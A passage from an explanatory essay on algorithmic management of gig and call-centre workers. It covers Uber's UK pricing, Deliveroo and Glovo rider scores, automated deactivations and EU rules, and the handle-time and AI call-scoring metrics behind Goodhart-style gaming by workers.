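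Where log-offs work, they are gaming in the strict sense, and passengers pay most of the cost.

### What changed for drivers in the UK

Uber's pricing can also work against drivers. When Uber launched in the UK, fares depended on time and distance, and the company took a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its share varies.

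In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied how this affected drivers by using people's right under data protection law to obtain the data a company holds on them. With Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, they gathered 258 drivers' records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records included Uber's own figures for individual trips, which outsiders rarely see.

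Researchers calculated Uber drivers' hourly pay in two ways, both adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel and insurance. The first counted all the time a driver was online and available. An employment tribunal had ruled that this time was work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2021. The second counted only the time Uber pays for, when a driver is on the way to a passenger or carrying them.

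| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time online and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time to pickup and on trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Longer waits account for most of the gap between the two changes. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of online time that Uber paid for, which fell from about 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.50 an hour in the second year. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while driving. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for an offer than carrying passengers.

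Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if the £18.52 and £17.07 figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips the company kept more than half. It also tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares, so averaging the percentages understates its share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

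The researchers also calculated what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs. It rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing began. Dynamic pricing doesn't account for all of this increase, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and a time when the commission was still 20%, and the figures don't appear to be adjusted for inflation.

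The evidence that pay became much less predictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict 2023 pay, which they attribute to dynamic pricing. But a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, and one trained on 2019 trips did well for 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, those two models should have failed too.

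The study can't establish how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited heavily. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who request their data through a campaign group may be unhappier with the company than most.

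Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years, though it varied between drivers and from week to week. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside fees from its share, but Binns and colleagues do not, so the two sides are partly measuring different things. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber also said that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer.

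### What Uber's algorithms leave out

When drivers coordinate log-offs, the proxy fails the company that uses it. Uber wants surge prices to reflect real shortages, so it has its own reasons to stop drivers from faking them. By contrast, if the UK results are right, Uber kept more money per hour of driving while drivers waited longer without pay, which would not be a failure by the standard of Uber's revenue. Idle drivers cost Uber very little and help passengers get a car quickly, so keeping them busy does little to help software maximize revenue or minimize passengers' waits.

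Uber hasn't published the full objective of its pricing software, so this is an inference from the results. The waiting could also have a less sinister explanation. If almost anyone with a suitable licence and car can join, higher pay attracts more drivers, who then share the available trips until hourly pay falls. No pricing formula could prevent this unless the platform also limited the number of drivers or paid them to wait. Even so, drivers would earn less because there were too many of them, and Uber would have little reason to fix that.

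Simulations suggest that platforms would behave differently if drivers' waiting time cost them money. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets (2025)* models a minimum wage for drivers, which substantially affects their income but may also raise fares and threaten the platform's survival. If the platform responds by locking some drivers out of the app, its profits recover and the remaining drivers earn more, but many others lose their work and passengers get worse service. A minimum wage could therefore correct the platform's incentive to keep too many drivers waiting.

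Critics also suspect that Uber tailors pay to individuals. Len Sherman, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that Uber now needs to pay only the minimum that any driver will accept for a trip. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on offering different trips to different drivers, partly based on their behaviour. There would be a ratchet effect if Uber offered drivers less because they had accepted low-paying trips. The UK data does not clearly support this. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of their offers, the opposite of what a ratchet would produce, although they may have accepted more because their offers were better.

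Lyft, by contrast, has set a floor of 70% on drivers' weekly share of earnings. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies (2026)*, which studies the change, notes that drivers who had previously earned a higher share might see the floor as an attempt by Lyft to increase its own cut. A similar floor would probably do little for most of the UK drivers, because the median driver already received 71% of the fare and a guaranteed share of fares doesn't pay drivers for the time they spend waiting for a trip.

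## Rider scores and automated account closures on European platforms

In Italy, the delivery platforms Deliveroo and Glovo had riders book shifts in advance and let those with the best scores choose first, so a low score could leave a rider with little work to choose from. Italian authorities examined both systems and described the scores in their decisions in more detail than the platforms had given riders.

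### Deliveroo's booking ranking

Every Monday, Deliveroo opened its calendar for the following week at three different times. In an order dated 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court, set out who could book when. One rider, who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions suing Deliveroo, estimated how many hours each could get:

| Calendar opened | Riders admitted | Hours a rider could book |
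|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best-scoring 15% | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

The hours are one man's estimate, but Deliveroo's own witness agreed that booking early gave riders more choice.

Deliveroo assigned riders to groups based on two figures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session but didn't log in from inside the delivery zone within the first 15 minutes. Participation counted how often a rider was available between 8 pm and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday, the main hours for ordering food. Deliveroo calculated both over a rider's last 14 days of work, but never gave the court the exact formula.

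A small drop in a rider's scores could mean much less work. The rider who testified once cancelled weekend sessions at short notice. His reliability fell from 86% to 81%, his participation also fell, and he dropped from the second group to the third. He estimated that this left him at least 11 fewer hours to book each week. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the figures, but its website warned riders that they could.

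Riders who missed a session lost the same amount of reliability in the ranking whether they had overslept, had flu or were on strike. The court ruled that this was indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

Deliveroo argued that its riders were self-employed and that booking sessions was optional. It said riders could cancel until a session began, and a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and decline every order. The court replied that logging in meant travelling to the delivery zone, which a sick rider may be unable to do and a striker shouldn't have to. Cancelling early would let Deliveroo find a replacement and defeat the strike. Riders could also work without booking, but only if a session still had room, and the rider who testified had never found such a session.

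Deliveroo's exceptions further weakened its defence. Staff could use a program that simulated attendance to preserve a rider's figures if an accident had stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts or the platform had crashed. The court concluded that the company was able to excuse absences and had chosen not to excuse illness or strikes.

The ruling is good evidence of how the ranking worked, but not of how many riders it harmed. The unions didn't have to identify an individual victim, and nobody counted the lost hours. A union official did testify that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work. Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020, so the court ordered it to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000.

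Reliability may still have been a good metric for Deliveroo's purposes. A rider with flu leaves the same gap in the schedule as one who overslept, and a rider with a chronic illness may be more likely to miss the next shift. A more accurate forecast of attendance could rank that rider even lower. The court objected to penalizing riders for legally protected absences, and better prediction would not resolve that objection. In this respect, the case resembles an externality more than Goodhart's law.

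### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy, gave its riders an "excellence score". Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) reports that the Italian data regulator fined Foodinho €2.6 million that year and told it to check its algorithms for discrimination. The regulator investigated again after Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died following a road accident during a delivery in October 2022. The resulting decision, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), gives the weights that applied to Galassi's account:

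| Component | What it measured | Weight | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% | 2.25 |
| Customer rating | Customers' feedback on the rider | 33% | 1.65 |
| High demand | Share of the week's six busiest hours worked | 17% | 0.85 |
| No-show | Booked shifts without a check-in | 5% | 0.25 |

Each component was scored from 0 to 5 and then weighted, so a perfect attendance record could add only a quarter of a point, while a large number of orders could add nine times as much. The weights varied by city, and recent work counted for more than older work. Riders with higher scores could book from the calendar earlier.

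Foodinho scaled each component against all the riders in the city:

scaled value = 5 × (rider's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In the company's example, customer ratings in a city run from 4 to 5, and a rider with a rating of 4.8 gets a scaled value of 4. If the riders with the worst ratings leave and the lowest rating rises to 4.6, the same 4.8 gets a scaled value of 2.5. This lowers the rider's total score by about half a point, even though customers are just as satisfied. As with Amazon's percentile rule, riders can't secure a good score by reaching a fixed standard.

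The score could also reinforce itself. Riders with high scores chose their shifts first, which helped them deliver more orders, and the number of orders was the largest component of the score. A newcomer would start with few orders and choose shifts later, even if they delivered every meal perfectly.

In some ways Foodinho's rules were more lenient than Deliveroo's. Riders could cancel a shift without penalty up to a minute before it began. The score covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform, so a week of illness didn't in itself reduce it. But a rider whose health or childcare allowed only short shifts would deliver fewer orders over those 28 days, and the score didn't account for the reason. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali warned that measuring performance this way could disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health, and that customers' ratings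 could reflect their prejudices. It considered these risks inherent in the design, but didn't measure how much they affected riders' scores.

Foodinho replied that the score used no protected characteristic, even indirectly. It also argued that the system wasn't fully automated, because staff supervised it and sometimes added places to a time slot by hand. Extra places help low-ranked riders, but a manager who adds them doesn't check whether any rider's score is fair. Courts in Palermo and Turin had also found that Foodinho used fully automated systems.

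The regulator fined Foodinho €5 million, and Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the company must prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback. The decision also covered facial recognition and location tracking, so the size of the fine is weak evidence of how much harm the score caused. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho chose not to contest the corrective measures and got another 90 days to make the changes.

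### When software closes an account

After Galassi's fatal accident, a Foodinho employee disabled his account by hand so that nobody else could use it. The list of permitted reasons didn't include death, so the recorded reason was "other". The software then automatically sent him a standard deactivation message, which the company later called a mistake. A person had decided to disable the account, but that alone didn't ensure that anyone handled the case with care.

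Foodinho closed 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022 and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 riders had delivered an order that year by late December, so the blocks must include repeated blocks of the same account or blocks of inactive accounts. Many blocks had little to do with performance. The software could suspend riders who held too much of customers' cash, had an expired document or had reached an earnings limit, and staff restored the account once the rider dealt with the problem.

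For suspected fraud and similar offences, Foodinho suspended the account and gave the rider six days to respond by email. It closed the account if the rider didn't reply or if staff rejected the explanation. Software bugs could also lead to unjustified blocks, because the system recorded a failed attempt when a bug closed the app during a facial-recognition check. Foodinho paused the checks in July 2022 to fix the problem.

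Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and permanently for persistently low ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a collective complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* adds that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers. Uber says it will appeal what it calls a "disproportionate fine" over historic practices, according to Gilbert's *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority* (2026).

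Even fairly accurate software can wrongly flag many drivers if fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and that the software catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest drivers. It would flag 900 guilty drivers and 1,980 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged drivers would be innocent. A human reviewer can greatly reduce the harm, but only by investigating the cases and overturning many of the flags.

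In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what human review of automated decisions requires, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Uber said its fraud decisions were not fully automated, because a team in Kraków reviewed the software's signals before deactivating a driver.

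The court was not persuaded, and called the human role little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and the drivers had not spoken with them before losing their accounts. European data protection authorities had already issued guidance that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so merely confirming the software's output isn't enough.

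In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain automated assessments that included a fraud probability score and an earnings profile. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to deny drivers an explanation. The rulings gave drivers a way to find out why they had been penalized, which they need to know to show that a decision was wrong.

Foodinho's procedure looks better than Uber's on one point, because riders could reply in writing. But the Italian regulator found that employees of outside contractors carried out many deactivations, and that the company's documents didn't show that it had given these workers the necessary instructions. Without those instructions, they would have been poorly placed to overrule the software.

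The share of decisions that reviewers overturn would help show whether the review is more than nominal. In the invented example, competent reviewers would clear more than two-thirds of the flagged drivers, so a review that confirmed 99% of the flags would be nominal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, but an error rate anywhere near that would be a strong reason to review cases before cutting off a worker's income.

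### The EU directive and the ILO convention

EU Directive 2024/2831, known as the Platform Work Directive, turns several of these ideas into general rules. Chinese regulators have focused on delivery times, and US quota laws on work targets, but the directive regulates automated monitoring and decisions more broadly. Its main requirements are:

- Transparency: platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending or closing an account.
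- Banned data: platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data when they are not working or available for work, or use data to infer their health or union membership.
- Human oversight: at least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. The staff responsible need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.
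- Review: workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and ask the platform to review it. The platform must answer within two weeks.
- Safety: platforms must assess the risks of accidents, psychological strain and physical strain, and may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

The requirement for competence and authority is close to what the Amsterdam court looked for, and it should make purely formal approval harder to defend. But the rule that a person must make the decision covers only account closures and decisions that cause equivalent harm. Moving a rider from Deliveroo's 11:00 group to its 17:00 group might not qualify, though one rider estimated that this could remove nearly all of a rider's bookable hours.

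The ban on inferring health or union membership also limits how a platform can fix a ranking like Deliveroo's. The platform can't excuse absences by searching riders' data for signs of illness or union activity. It could let riders submit a reason, or ignore a certain number of missed shifts without asking why. The second option protects privacy better, but would also excuse some riders who overslept.

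The ban on collecting data outside work would have applied to Foodinho's app, which until August 2023 could track riders' locations even when they hadn't opened it.

The directive's safety rules are the most relevant to dangerous deadlines, but they protect only people with an employment relationship, unlike most of its rules on algorithms. The directive presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. The number of riders the safety rules protect will therefore depend partly on how each country applies this presumption.

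Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said the country would miss the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for delays, but most riders will have to wait for the new protections.

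In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The draft that governments, employers and unions negotiated in 2025 would have required platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or affect their access to work. It also provided for written explanations and human review of decisions such as deactivations. The convention could extend protections beyond Europe, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

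### How far transparency helps

Explaining a score helps workers find errors, but also shows them what to maximize. A rider in Florence who learned that orders made up 45% of the excellence score and no-shows only 5% would have good reason to take more orders and worry less about missing a shift. Publishing the weights would be fairer to riders who had been guessing, but the number of orders would be no better a measure of good work. It could also make Goodhart's law more of a problem, because more riders would optimize the same proxy.

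There is still little research on whether transparency improves the work itself. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 gig workers in India who delivered food or parcels or drove for ride-hailing platforms. They asked how strictly algorithms controlled the work and how well the platform supported workers, for example through training, fair pay and feedback. They also asked about workers' performance, well-being and sense of long-term mutual obligation with the platform.

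They expected support to strengthen this sense of obligation, which would in turn improve performance. To estimate the second step, they used a method called double machine learning, with the model

Y = θ(W)·M + g(X, W) + U

Y is performance, M is the sense of obligation and W is the intensity of algorithmic control. X contains other characteristics such as age, experience and platform, and U is what the model leaves unexplained. Machine-learning models first predict Y and M from X and W, using data from other respondents. The researchers then subtract these predictions from the actual values and check whether people with a stronger sense of obligation than predicted also perform better than predicted. The strength of that link, θ, can vary freely with the level of control, so the method can fit a curve where an ordinary linear regression would fit a straight line.

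Multiplying θ by the estimated effect of support on obligation gives the indirect effect of support on performance:

| Intensity of algorithmic control | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.088 |
| Middle half | 0.041 |
| Highest quarter | 0.092 |

The link between support and performance was U-shaped, weakest under moderate control and stronger when control was low or high. This doesn't show that performance itself was worst under moderate control. Support's effect on well-being was positive and roughly constant at every level of control.

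Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that strict control works when workers can understand the rules and appeal decisions, whereas moderate control often leaves them confused. This is plausible, but the questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was, not how clear it was, so a strict platform with published rules could get the same score as one with secret rules. All the data also came from one survey, so differences between the people who work for different platforms might explain the curve. The study therefore gives a reason to test transparency but doesn't show that it works. A better test would give some workers a clear explanation and a right of appeal while keeping the level of control the same for everyone.

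A different problem arises when platforms give customers more information. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who used Chinese food-delivery platforms. Customers could see a courier's location, route and estimated arrival time, but often couldn't tell why an order was late, a problem the researchers call "visibility without causation". Many assumed that a courier whose dot had stopped moving was idle, or that one who took a detour was delivering someone else's order first. The courier might instead be waiting for the restaurant, avoiding a blocked road or passing through an area without a phone signal.

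Some couriers changed how they worked to look better on the map customers use to track orders. One knew faster shortcuts but often kept to the platform's route, because on the shortcuts he could lose his signal and disappear from the customer's screen. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its tracking data looked more likely to provoke a complaint. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The map was meant to show progress, but once customers judged couriers by it, couriers sometimes chose less efficient routes to look better on it.

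The interviews show that this happens, but not how often or how many minutes are lost. Meng and colleagues recruited participants through social media and had no comparison group outside China. Still, the finding raises doubts about scores like Foodinho's, in which customer ratings made up a third in Florence. If customers there misread delays in the same way, the score would penalize riders for slow restaurants and poor phone reception, and publishing the weights would not correct that.

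Meng and colleagues recommend explaining delays rather than just adding tracking data. An app could give an arrival window of 15 to 22 minutes instead of a single time, or tell the customer that the courier is waiting for a lift. Couriers could also report an obstacle, and the platform could confirm it if data from a nearby courier showed the same problem. But the researchers acknowledge that couriers could coordinate false reports, and that a courier working alone might be unable to get a real delay confirmed. Customers might then trust that courier less than if the courier had reported nothing.

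## Call-centre handle time and automated call scoring

In a call centre, a badly chosen metric can cost the firm itself money, because a customer whose problem isn't solved may call again. The best-known metric is average handle time, which covers the call and any follow-up work. In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe quote an adviser at BT, the British telecoms company, who said the company also measures the parts separately, such as the conversation and the time before the adviser presses "ready" for the next call.

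### Why firms want shorter calls

Salaries make up more than two-thirds of the cost of running a call centre, according to *Service Times in Call Centers*, by Gans, Liu and colleagues. To plan its staffing, a centre forecasts how many calls will arrive in each half-hour, uses a queueing model to find how many agents would keep waits acceptable, and draws up shifts. The number of agents it needs depends mainly on the number of calls multiplied by the handle time. If 1,200 customers call in an hour, six-minute calls would keep 120 agents continuously busy, while five-minute calls would keep 100 busy. The centre needs some spare agents in both cases, because calls arrive unevenly.

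Managers of large call centres told the researchers that cutting one second from the average call can save millions of dollars a year. This is plausible only for very large operations. If 6,000 full-time agents take three-minute calls and each costs $50,000 a year, cutting one second saves 1/180 of the work, or about 33 agents and $1.7 million a year.

Handle time is much less useful for judging individual agents over short periods. In call records from a US bank, the factors that Gans and colleagues could observe explained only a small part of the variation in call length, and they believe that what the call is about matters most. If calls average five minutes with a standard deviation of five minutes, the daily average for an agent who takes 50 calls has a standard error of 5/√50 = 0.7 minutes, or about 42 seconds, so many of the daily differences in handle time are probably luck. Over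 1,000 calls, the standard error falls to about 10 seconds. Yet a worker in Greece at Teleperformance, an outsourcing company, told Dencik and colleagues that the company gave daily feedback comparing each worker with the team.

### When a shorter call costs more

In a hypothetical call centre, calls take six minutes and solve 70% of customers' problems. Customers whose problems remain unsolved call again, with the same chance of success each time. The average customer therefore needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 calls, and the centre spends 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes per solved problem. Managers then press agents to hurry. Calls fall to five minutes but solve only 55% of problems, so each solved problem takes 5/0.55 = 9.1 minutes. Average handle time has fallen by 17%, but the time spent per solved problem has risen by 6%.

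The starting figure of 70% is realistic. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) cites surveys by SQM Group, a company that measures service quality at more than 500 North American call centres. In those surveys, first-contact resolution averaged 69%, and the rate was 14% lower for customers transferred between agents.

Some loss of quality can be worth accepting. In the example, five-minute calls would still save time if they solved more than 58% of problems. The result also depends on how many customers call back, since some give up:

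| Unsolved customers who call again | Minutes per customer, 6-minute calls | Minutes per customer, 5-minute calls | Never solved, 6-minute calls | Never solved, 5-minute calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 9.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 7.1 | 6.5 | 18% | 29% |
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 | 30% | 45% |

The shorter calls reduce the centre's total call time whenever fewer than five-sixths of the customers whose problems weren't solved call again. If customers who give up take their business elsewhere, the firm may still lose money. If they can't easily leave, because of a contract for example, the firm may profit from shorter calls at their expense. The same change in handle time can therefore be a case of Goodhart's law at a company that loses money from it and an externality at one that profits while its customers bear the harm.

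### Hang-ups, transfers and hurried calls

The clearest documented case of agents cheating customers comes from a small call centre at an Israeli bank in 1999. From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents answered lasted less than ten seconds. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) report in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* that the manager found this was mainly because agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and the share fell to 2% in the last two months of the year. If hang-ups explain the whole difference, agents cut off roughly 15,000 callers in ten months.

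The researchers add that agents often hang up on customers where incentive schemes overemphasize short calls, but they don't say that this bank had such a scheme. Tired agents have a reason to hang up under any metric, but when the metric is handle time, hanging up also makes their performance look better, since cutting off 5% of callers after a few seconds lowers the average by nearly 5%.

Gans and colleagues found possible signs of the same behaviour at the US bank. Calls that agents ended were shorter on average than calls that customers ended, though some of the calls agents ended may have been wrong numbers. When a call passed through several agents, the first agent's part also tended to be shorter, and most types of transferred calls took longer than average. An agent who quickly transfers difficult customers can therefore record short calls and leave the long ones to colleagues, much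 as Amazon's pickers can pass on slow routes.

Quick transfers aren't always gaming. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models a firm that chooses how long an agent should try to solve a problem before passing the customer to an expert. More time means fewer transfers and better service, but the best choice depends on how congested the centre is. To identify needless transfers, researchers would have to know whether the first agent could have solved the problem. Field evidence seems scarce both on that and on how often agents mark unsolved cases as closed.

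The evidence that agents hurry is better. Dencik and colleagues interviewed 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023, 22 in the UK and 12 in Greece. One BT worker said that advisers rush instead of doing what the customer needs, because they are conscious of the time. She also described an older colleague whose cases took longer because he listened to the customer before starting the work on the computer, and the company eventually "managed" him out. A worker in Greece said that handle times had become so short that people had to take the next call while still writing notes on the last one.

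Some rules also conflicted. An experienced BT adviser had to follow scripts that lengthened calls, while managers wanted calls as short as possible. Another BT worker could lose points when a customer's call delayed the start of a break. In Greece, workers put something heavy on the keyboard or moved the mouse every few minutes to get around software that monitored their activity. Another worker there felt the job was less about helping callers than about having to "please the system".

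Many of the interviewees were recruited through trade unions and personal contacts, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. The interviewees mostly blamed managers, company culture and the business model, not the software. That fits the evidence on handle time, which a stopwatch could measure, because the harm comes largely from the target and from what happens to people who miss it.

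### Scoring every call

A firm can try to correct for the faults of handle time by also measuring call quality. Traditionally, a supervisor listened to a few of each agent's calls, usually perhaps 5%, according to *From Efficiency to Experience*, a podcast from Callbi, which sells speech-analysis software. Software can now check every call. Speech recognition transcribes each recording, and a second program, sometimes a large language model, checks the transcript for required phrases, mistakes and signs that the customer is unhappy. Some products also score the tone of voice or the emotion in it. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) has chapters on emotion measurement and on two vendors, Cogito and CallMiner.

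Checking every call greatly reduces the role of luck in an agent's score. If an agent handles 90% of calls correctly, a random sample of 50 would usually give a score between about 82% and 98%. With 1,000 calls, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. Checking every call also stops a supervisor from choosing an agent's worst calls to review.

Scoring more calls doesn't correct an error that the software makes repeatedly, and it makes the resulting unfair difference between agents look more reliable. For example, if the software misses a required phrase in 2% of one agent's calls and in 8% of the calls of a colleague whose accent it handles badly, the colleague gets 60 more false failures per 1,000 calls.

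Some evidence suggests that speech recognition has this weakness in practice. UC Today's *AI in Contact Centers* describes a study based on 13 interviews, in which customer-service staff at a Chinese power company said the software often mistranscribed callers because of their accents, pronunciation or speed. That system assisted agents and didn't score them, but a scoring system that relies on transcripts would be affected by the same errors, and an agent who served more callers with strong accents could get a worse score. Independent tests of whether call scores penalize agents for their own accents seem to be rare, as do tests of emotion scores in working call centres.

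Even an accurate tone score doesn't show whether a call helped, because an agent can sound warm without solving the customer's problem. A Teleperformance worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that supervisors asked for more empathy, a lower voice and faster speech. Some systems also predict the rating a customer would give, but that rating is itself only a proxy for good service.

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the employer uses it. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that some employers used AI feedback only for coaching, so workers could adopt the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. Others fed the scores directly into performance evaluations. This removed much of the context and made the evaluations more arbitrary, although managers had probably wanted to make them more rigorous.

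### Stress, dismissals and union limits

*Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), a study for the Communications Workers of America union, found that punitive uses of monitoring were associated with more stress, according to the Partnership on AI. The study also found more stress among workers who had experienced or feared outsourcing. A company that monitors harshly may also outsource more, so these correlations can't show how much of the stress comes from monitoring.

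In an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, a labour researcher at McMaster University in Canada, described a newer problem. In the past, when a manager criticized an agent for a bad call, the union could point to poor training or a good record over the past year. Now a manager who wants to get rid of an agent, perhaps for complaining or taking a lot of leave, can search AI-generated transcripts for every mistake they have made. O'Brady said arbitrators often look at this evidence without seeing that the company has targeted the worker.

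Automated scoring of every call can put even good agents at risk of dismissal. An agent who takes 12,000 calls a year and makes an error in 1% of them makes 120 errors. A supervisor who reviewed 5% of the calls would find about six, whereas accurate software would find them all. A list of 120 errors is weak evidence of poor work unless the employer also discloses how many errors the same software finds among colleagues. An appeal that checks only whether each error is real would therefore uphold almost any agent's dismissal.

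Unions have negotiated some limits. O'Brady mentioned an agreement that forbids tracking calls by keyword, and others that restrict managers' use of performance data to discipline workers. In cases his team studied in Germany and Italy, companies could monitor teams but not individuals. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared two similar telecoms companies in Germany and Norway and found that worker representatives in both had protected privacy and discretion. They used different means, including legal rights to take part in company decisions, data protection law and established cooperation between employers and labour.

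Team-only monitoring also has a statistical advantage. Pooling the calls of 20 agents reduces the noise in the average by a factor of about 4.5, and an agent who hangs up on customers improves the team's figure by only a twentieth as much as their own. But a manager can't use the team's figure to find the agent who is hanging up or the one who needs help. O'Brady says survey evidence links better customer service to workers who have autonomy and don't fear punishment. That supports gentler monitoring, though well-run companies may have better service, more autonomy and less fear for other reasons.

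### When AI help made agents faster

Faster agents don't always give worse service, which weakens the case against speed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat for a large US software company. Most worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

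The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Members of the same team got access at different times because the budget was limited and only two people could train agents to use it. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after they got access with the change among agents who didn't yet have it, allowing for experience and differences between months. During the study, 1,636 agents used the assistant.

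With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. The average chat length fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to rule out chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Chat time per solved problem, the measure used in the worked example, fell 10%, from 43/0.82 = 52.4 minutes to 39.3/0.833 = 47.2 minutes.

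The largest gains went to the least skilled fifth of agents, who solved 36% more problems per hour. The researchers attribute this to the assistant passing on the methods of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on chats labelled with handling time and whether the agent solved the problem, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Managers, by contrast, could review only a small fraction of chats, and often just told agents to reduce their handle time without explaining how. Agents who had closely followed the assistant's advice remained faster during its outages, so they had probably learned from it.

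This is consistent with the multitask model, in which a stronger incentive for speed draws effort away from care. The company got its gains by giving agents a tool that made the work easier, which can improve speed without sacrificing quality, rather than by raising the reward for speed. The study therefore shows that faster service can be just as good, but it doesn't show that pressing people to hurry is harmless.

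The study has some weaknesses. Managers chose who got access first, although the results were similar when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date. Subcontractors didn't record quality for all agents. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of agents' pay, and these depended partly on targets such as chats per hour or the share of problems solved. If agents could influence whether the company counted a chat as solved, they had a motive to get doubtful cases counted.

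A later experiment counted how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, a measure that is harder for agents to game. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese company Alibaba, which randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats about order issues such as refunds and exchanges.

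| Effect of access to the assistant | US software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
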